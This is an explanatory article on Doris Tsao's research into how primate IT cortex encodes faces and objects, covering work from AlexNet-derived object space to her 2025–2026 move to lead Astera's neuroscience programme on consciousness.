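Chang and Tsao could build a space for faces by lining up landmarks, but this does not work for objects in general, because a spider and a chair have no landmarks in common. Bao and his colleagues took their dimensions from AlexNet, an artificial neural network that classifies photographs using eight layers of units. They ran the 1,224 pictures through it and applied principal component analysis to the activity of the units in the sixth layer. Fifty dimensions captured 85% of the variation. The first ran roughly from stubby to spiky and the second from animate to inanimate.

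These two dimensions divide objects into four groups. Faces are stubby and animate, and animal bodies are spiky and animate. The no man's land cells responded most strongly to spiky, inanimate objects. No known patches corresponded to the fourth group, stubby inanimate objects such as radios and cups. The team scanned monkeys viewing such objects and found a network of patches that responded most strongly to them.

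Recordings from 482 cells outside the face patches showed that these cells also follow an axis code, though it fits them less well than it fits face cells. In the 29 cells that the team used to test the fit, the code explained 56% of the variation that was not due to noise, compared with 80% in Chang's study. The team could reconstruct objects only approximately, by searching a large collection of other pictures for the closest match.

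Bao and colleagues checked whether their map merely reflected familiar categories. They repeated the scans with silhouettes and with artificial shapes that resembled no real object but had the right coordinates in object space. The four networks appeared in the same arrangement. In a separate test, coordinates described the body patch's responses better than the label "body" did. The second dimension's name, animate to inanimate, is less certain, because with a different set of 1,593 pictures the dimension ran from curved to straight-edged shapes.

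When the paper appeared in June 2020, Tsao directed Caltech's Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Center for Systems Neuroscience. The wider Chen Institute at Caltech had helped fund both Chang's and Bao's work. The National Academy of Sciences elected Tsao a member the same year.

### What a match with a network establishes

Bao told Caltech Magazine that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a deep network had correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain. He thought the brain and the network might share a computational mechanism.

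The prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit. Researchers fit each cell by choosing 50 weights to suit its responses, and having so many weights to adjust makes a good fit easier to get. The search for stubby patches could have failed, so its success suggests that the first two dimensions capture something real about how IT cortex is organised.

The brain may not arrive at those dimensions in the same way as AlexNet. Bao's team compared the leading dimensions and resulting maps of eight other networks with AlexNet's. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* reports that all the network designs it tested matched human brain scans to a similar degree after training and fitting. If many different mechanisms fit the data, the fit cannot show which of them the brain uses. Perhaps any system that learns to tell objects apart ends up with similar dimensions.

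Chang and Tsao had found a hint of this in 2017, in a small network they trained to identify 500 people. The axis code explained 80% of the variation in its units' responses, against 68% for the exemplar code, even though they had not trained the network to use axes and the task might seem to favor one exemplar unit per person.

It is also unclear how far the map applies to people, so the Belgian project *The spatial and temporal structure of visual object space* set out to test it in humans. The evidence that humans use the axis code is more direct. Wadia, a graduate student in Tsao's laboratory, recorded 384 visually responsive neurons in the IT cortex of 12 epilepsy patients and found that neurons there encode axes of object space, as in macaques.

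### A code for faces or for everything

The 2017 and 2020 studies support somewhat different accounts of how the brain processes faces. Chang's dimensions exist only for faces, which suggests a specialised system, whereas Bao's object space includes faces along with all other objects. If Bao's account is right, a face cell should have a single axis that applies to everything the monkey sees.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, argued for a general code. The team, which included Livingstone, analysed how cells in and around the face patches responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and revealed information about its tuning that responses to faces alone did not. Colour and simple measures of shape could not explain this. The finding seriously challenges the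 approach of Tsao and others, who had studied face cells almost entirely with faces.

Other evidence supported specialisation. Stimulating a face patch distorts how monkeys see faces but not other objects, and people judge the parts of a face best when they see them in a whole, upright face.

Tsao's laboratory gave its answer after she had left Caltech. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the same AlexNet dimensions to calculate two axes for each face cell, one from its responses to about 1,400 objects and the other from about 1,500 faces. If the cells used a general code, the two axes should match, but they were almost unrelated. Nearly all the object axes pointed towards the region of object space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions.

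Shi and colleagues found out why by examining the responses in 20-millisecond slices. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes were aligned, as Vinken's team would expect. Then the face axis changed abruptly. In 62% of cells in the middle patch ML, it reversed direction in the first two dimensions of object space, and cells became tuned to finer details that distinguish one face from another. Objects did not trigger this change. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a switch from detecting a face to working out whose it is. In support of this, reconstructions from later activity were better for identifying individuals when they used enough cells.

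On this account, Vinken's team was right about the first tenth of a second but missed the switch because it did not analyse how tuning changed over time. Chang and Tsao had also missed it in their original study, because they counted all the spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds and so averaged over both phases. The formula can still describe a cell at any one moment, but **a** changes over time.

The switch also counts against AlexNet as a model of how the brain recognises faces, because AlexNet passes signals forward only once and its units keep the same tuning throughout. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Tsao said that a code that changes over time "could provide a new model for AI systems". Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who was not involved in the study, doubted in the same article that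 the switch necessarily marks a move from detection to identification. He suggested that it might instead reflect a change in how the brain organises the image, or in conscious experience.

The cause of the switch is still uncertain. It happens later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM probably does not cause it in ML. A simulation showed that cells inhibiting their neighbours could be enough, but Tsao told The Transmitter that her team did not yet have "clinching evidence" that local circuits cause it. She also made a prediction relevant to Fahrenfort's point, that the code should switch when someone mistakes a piece of burnt toast for a face, as it does for a real face.

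## Berkeley, the Kavli Prize and the move to Astera (2021 to December 2026)

Tsao moved from Caltech to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. Her laboratory now had Neuropixels probes, silicon needles with thousands of contacts that can record hundreds of neurons at once. In 2024 the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed her about the laboratory's research for an episode of his podcast, Mindscape, titled *Doris Tsao on How the Brain Turns Vision Into the World*. By then much of the research had shifted from faces to how the brain picks out objects and produces conscious experience.

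### Familiar faces and tree shrews

Chang and Tsao had worked out the axis code using faces unfamiliar to the monkeys. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), Liang She, Tsao and colleagues asked whether the same cells also hold the memory of a familiar face. They recorded from AM and from two face patches further along. One is in perirhinal cortex, a region closely tied to memory, and the other is at the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe.

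The team compared each cell's axis for familiar faces with its axis for unfamiliar ones. In AM and perirhinal cortex, the two axes were similar at first, but the axis for familiar faces rotated away from the axis for unfamiliar faces later in the response.

Suppose a cell starts with the axis (1, 0). It responds with 5 to both the face (5, 0) and the face (5, 4), so its response does not distinguish them. If both faces are familiar and the axis then rotates to (0.6, 0.8), the responses become 3 and 6.2, which do distinguish them. The same cells can therefore encode what a face looks like and, moments later, something that depends on whether it has been seen before. In the formula for the axis code, the weights **a** depend on familiarity as well as on the cell.

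Liang She's team also silenced the perirhinal patch while recording in AM. The rotation in AM was unchanged, so perirhinal cortex is probably not its source. The team suspects that a mechanism within IT cortex produces it.

The study conflicts with work from Freiwald's laboratory. In *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole* (2021), Sofia Landi, Freiwald and colleagues described temporal-pole cells that responded to personally familiar faces, and proposed them as the long-sought link between seeing a person and remembering them. At the temporal pole, She's team found only a weak rotation, and the size of a cell's response was not a stable sign of familiarity in any of the three patches. The two groups used different sets of faces, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result shows that a monkey uses these signals to recognise anyone. Testing that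 would require changing the signals and observing the animal's behaviour.

In a 2025 paper, *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, Frank Lanfranchi, Tsao and colleagues tested how far the code for objects extends beyond monkeys. They used Neuropixels probes to record across the visual system of tree shrews, small mammals that are closely related to primates and see far better than mice. They found that an elaborate representation of objects, which appears only in IT cortex in macaques, was already present in V2, the second cortical stage, in tree shrews. V2 contained a complete object space and strongly face-selective cells, and its activity identified objects about as well as activity in the rear of macaque IT cortex does. Tsao told Carroll that the visual hierarchy probably began shallow and grew deeper. That is plausible, but tree shrews are relatives of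 primates, not their ancestors, so their short hierarchy could also be a later simplification.

### Objects from overlapping views

The research described so far concerns recognising an object that an experimenter has already isolated and placed on a screen. In an ordinary scene, the brain also has to work out which parts of the image belong together (segmentation) and which objects are the same ones it saw a moment ago (tracking).

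Tsao and her father, Thomas Tsao, offered a mathematical answer in *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking*, published in PNAS in 2022. It grew out of his early theory of moving receptive fields and a textbook on differential topology that she had brought home from Caltech. Topology studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. The argument runs roughly as follows:

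1. Mathematicians describe a surface as a collection of overlapping patches, much as an atlas covers the Earth with overlapping maps. Each view of an object supplies one patch.
2. Two eyes, or one eye that moves, supply views that overlap. Within a single surface, a smooth mapping matches each point in the shared part of one view to exactly one point in the other.
3. At the edge of an object this mapping breaks down, because one view includes a strip of background that the object hides in the other. A line painted on the object causes no such break. The breaks therefore separate true borders from mere markings, which solves segmentation.
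4. If view A overlaps view B, and B overlaps C, then all three show the same surface, even if A and C have nothing in common. A chain of this kind connects someone's face to the back of their head, which solves tracking.

The brain would still need a way to find the mappings, and this is where the moving receptive fields come in. A cell's measurement of an image is

*m* = Σ *f*(*x*) *I*(*x*),

where *I*(*x*) is the brightness at position *x* and *f*(*x*) is the weight the receptive field gives to that position. If the image shifts ten pixels to the right, *m* will usually change. If the receptive field shifts by ten pixels too, *m* returns to its old value, and the size of the shift reveals how the two views correspond. As in the early theory, the receptive field must also warp when a change of view distorts the image.

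The Tsaos showed that a computer program based on these ideas could segment and track objects in cluttered synthetic video without any learning, whereas most computer-vision systems learn to do this from large numbers of examples.

This is a real mathematical achievement, but it leaves some difficult cases. Overlap alone cannot link views of an object from before and after it passes completely behind a wall, because no view in between shows it. A cup on a table forms a nearly continuous surface with it, yet people see two things. More importantly, nobody has shown that the brain works this way. Tsao said in the interview that "we don't understand that at all," referring to how the brain gets from raw features to discrete objects.

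She nevertheless thinks the problem matters well beyond vision. Once the brain treats something as a persistent object, it can attach a label to it, associate it with other things and think about it when it is absent. Tsao therefore sees object tracking as the likely origin of symbolic thought. She is looking for the tracking process in the dorsal stream, the visual pathway that guides action, rather than in the ventral stream, which contains the face patches.

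### Perception as something the brain generates

The laboratory's other large question was how vision becomes conscious. Before the move to Berkeley, Janis Hesse and Tsao (2020) had studied binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer perceives first one and then the other. Earlier experiments had trained animals to report what they saw, so the neural activity might have reflected the act of reporting. Hesse and Tsao instead inferred the monkey's perception from its eye movements. Many face-patch cells still followed the picture the monkey perceived, although the population also carried information about the other picture.

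At Berkeley, Tsao became interested in the idea that the brain generates what people consciously see, using signals from the eyes mainly to decide what to generate. She likes the idea because it explains why perception is so consistent. In a well-known drawing, the same outline looks like either a vase or two faces in profile. A viewer who sees the vase sees both edges as part of it, and nobody sees a face on the left and half a vase on the right. Yet the cells that assign the left edge to an object do not communicate directly with those that assign the right edge. If a higher area interprets the outline as a vase and sends that interpretation back down, both groups of cells will assign their edges to the vase.

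In 2024 Tsao said the laboratory had spent about five years looking for evidence of this kind of feedback and that "the jury is still out." Wadia's recordings in epilepsy patients provide some support. When the patients imagined an object they had seen, roughly 40% of the cells with axis tuning became active again in the pattern they had shown during viewing. The human brain can evidently reactivate part of the code without a picture, but this does not show that it also generates what people see with their eyes open.

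Tsao also told Carroll about a more radical, then unpublished finding. She believes conscious perception comes in discrete frames, separated by gaps of up to a few hundred milliseconds in which the neurons do not represent what the viewer consciously sees. She cited the wagon wheel illusion as support. A spinning wheel can seem to turn backwards on film because the camera takes separate frames, and people sometimes see the same effect in continuous light.

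The illusion is weak evidence that the brain sees in discrete frames. In *Illusory motion reversal is caused by rivalry, not by perceptual snapshots of the visual field* (2004), Keith Kline, Alex Holcombe and David Eagleman showed people two rotating patterns side by side. If the brain took snapshots of the whole scene, both patterns should have appeared to reverse together, but they reversed independently. The case for discrete frames therefore depends on the neural recordings.

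### The 2024 Kavli Prize

The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters awards the Kavli Prize every two years in three fields, with $1 million for each. The 2024 neuroscience prize went to Kanwisher, Freiwald and Tsao for discovering the specialised system, which includes the face patches, that represents faces in the brains of humans and other primates. Tsao's Berkeley work on objects and consciousness played little part in the award.

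Kanwisher found the human face area by looking for it in each person separately. Averaging many brains together would have blurred it, because its exact position varies from person to person. Her evidence could show where the brain processes faces, but little about how it does so.

Tsao took the method to monkeys, where that limit did not apply. Freiwald joined her for the electrode recordings, and they planned and published most of the key experiments of that period together, so dividing the results between them would be artificial. Later, Tsao's laboratory concentrated on the mathematical form of the code and extended it to objects in general, while Freiwald's, at Rockefeller, gave more attention to the social function of faces, including how the brain handles moving faces and familiar individuals.

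### Astera Neuro

In December 2025 the Astera Institute, a California nonprofit co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, named Tsao chief scientist of a new neuroscience programme. Astera (2025) promised the programme at least $600 million over ten years. Few university laboratories could expect that much, and the institute argues that the money will pay for coordinated engineering that neither universities nor medical implant companies are set up to do.

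Astera is betting that the brain's internal model of the world is compositional, meaning it has basic units and rules for combining them, as a language has words and a grammar. The idea is appealing because experimenters might need far fewer recordings to decode such a model. For example, ten objects in ten possible positions make 100 scenes. If the brain had an unrelated pattern of activity for each scene, an experimenter would have to record all 100. If it combines a pattern for the object with a pattern for the position, 20 recordings might be enough, and the rule for combining the patterns would predict the rest.

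The programme needs to identify the rule for combining the units as much as the units themselves. Simply adding together the patterns for "cube", "ball", "left" and "right" gives the same result whether the cube is on the left or the right. Any compositional code has to solve this binding problem.

Astera goes further on its *Neuro* page and proposes that consciousness is the process of building symbols and composing them into a model of reality. Symbols here are stable, persistent representations of things in the world and of the self. Tsao's work on object tracking clearly influenced this proposal, though the wording is the institute's.

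Evidence for one of these two claims is not necessarily evidence for the other, because the brain might use a compositional code for objects while conscious experience depends on something else. A person staring into featureless fog or feeling a vague low mood is having an experience, but it is hard to say which persistent symbols make it up.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about related ideas for years, independently of Astera's programme. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, argue that the mind uses language-like structures widely, including to keep track of objects. Ned Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues that perception is more like a picture than a sentence and does not require concepts. If Block is right, a grammar of symbols may describe thought better than it describes seeing. Astera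 says that the compositional framework "remains a hypothesis", and no one has yet carried out the test it proposes.

### Writing activity into the brain

For that test, Tsao's team will first record from large numbers of neurons across many stimuli and behaviours to identify the units and the rules. It will then impose patterns of activity on the brain and see whether they produce the predicted experience. The test would be most convincing if the team imposed the pattern for a combination it had never recorded, such as a familiar object in a new place, and the animal acted as if the object were there.

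One tool is holographic optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light and then uses shaped beams to activate chosen cells. There is already evidence from mice that the general approach can work. In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, James Marshel and colleagues (2019) used light to activate small groups of visual cortex cells that preferred stripes at a particular angle, and the mice behaved as though they had seen those stripes.

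In *Facephenes and rainbows* (2017), Gerwin Schalk, Kanwisher and colleagues describe passing current into the face area of an epilepsy patient, who reported seeing parts of faces on objects such as a ball. These results are impressive, but stripes are a very simple percept, and the patient's doctors could not choose whose face appeared. Astera wants to write whole sequences of symbols at the resolution of single neurons, eventually in people.

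If a monkey reaches for an object that is not there, the pattern has clearly produced the behaviour that normally goes with seeing the object, but researchers would still have to infer that the monkey had the experience of seeing it. That inference is reasonable because a monkey's visual system is so like ours. Human volunteers could simply describe what they saw. The inference would be much weaker for a machine.

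The same methods could have medical uses. The institute gives the example of a visual prosthesis that restores natural sight to blind people, whereas existing devices tend to produce scattered points of light. It also hopes to treat disorders such as depression and schizophrenia at their source. Both uses depend on the basic science succeeding and on safe ways to put such tools into a human brain.

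Astera has also decided to share the research only outside traditional journals, releasing data, code, methods and results as they become available. Tsao has some reason to welcome this, after *Nature* rejected the 2006 face-patch paper. Open data would also let critics run their own analyses, as Vinken's team did with face cells. But referees catch errors, and outsiders should examine especially closely any claim to have engineered a conscious experience. Junior scientists may also find it difficult to get university jobs later without journal papers. Much will depend on whether Astera can persuade independent researchers to review the work.

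### The link to artificial intelligence

Astera has run a research programme on artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2020. In February 2026 it hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead that work. George had co-founded Vicarious, a company known for using relatively little training data to break CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) put the commitment to AI at more than $1 billion over the coming decade.

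George's group is to work closely with Tsao's. Findings about the brain would suggest new designs for AI, and engineering problems would suggest new experiments. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI* page, the group's questions include how an agent can keep learning from experience and how it can work out which of its actions led to a rare reward. Building a working system would be a demanding test of a theory of the brain, though a design can work well in a computer without being the one the brain uses.

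McCaleb also argues that systems built on biological principles could be more efficient and "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, since it runs on about 20 watts. The argument about alignment is weaker, because people have human brains and still deceive and harm one another. It is also McCaleb's argument, not necessarily Tsao's.

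Tsao's comments on AI concern consciousness. In the interview with Carroll, she argued that natural selection acts on what animals do, so a creature that behaved exactly like a human but felt nothing would leave just as many descendants. She reasoned that either humans are conscious by sheer luck or any system with all of our behaviours is likely to be conscious, and she favoured the second explanation.

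Tsao's argument does not rule out at least one other possibility, that consciousness might come with the particular way living brains produce behaviour. Evolution would then not have needed luck to produce consciousness, and a computer could produce the same behaviour without being conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025).

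Tsao thinks people may simply have to accept subjective experience as a basic fact, like the existence of matter, and she does not claim to know why it exists. She thinks science can discover which arrangements of neurons are conscious. She expects that "as AI matures and becomes conscious", researchers will be able to create new kinds of experience and find the laws that connect them to physical systems. Astera is more cautious. It treats whether AI systems can experience anything as an open question and looks to biological brains for the answer.

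### Berkeley, Astera and Hangzhou

In late November 2026, reports linked Tsao to a post in China. In *国际知名学者曹颖已任浙江钱塘高等研究院钱塘学者*, an article for the Chinese news site The Paper, 蒋 (2026) described a recruitment notice that a research institute in Hangzhou had posted on 19 November. The notice named Tsao as a "Qiantang Scholar" at a new institute for the study of consciousness, which would use fMRI and large-scale recordings in awake macaques. 蒋 concluded that she had already taken up the position.

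On 27 November the *South China Morning Post* reported that Tsao was leaving Berkeley to set up a laboratory at Tsientang University, which is still under construction in Hangzhou. *The Star* published much the same story in Malaysia the next day, under the title *Leading US brain scientist Doris Tsao joins Chinese university* (2026).

Tsao denied that she was moving to China. According to The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026), published on 2 December, she will stay in California to launch Astera Neuro, where she plans to study and engineer consciousness. Her statement is the best evidence of where she intends to work, but it does not explain the Hangzhou notice. A part-time or honorary title would be consistent with both, though whether she holds one is unclear.

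It is also slightly unclear whether Tsao has left Berkeley. The Transmitter describes her as "planning to leave" the university, which implies that she was still there in early December 2026. Astera's undated staff page lists her Berkeley professorship and her post as an HHMI Investigator as things she did "previously", but it may have been written in anticipation of her departure. The Transmitter's account is safer to rely on because it is dated and draws on Tsao herself. She is Astera's chief scientist for neuroscience and planned to leave Berkeley, but may not have done so yet.
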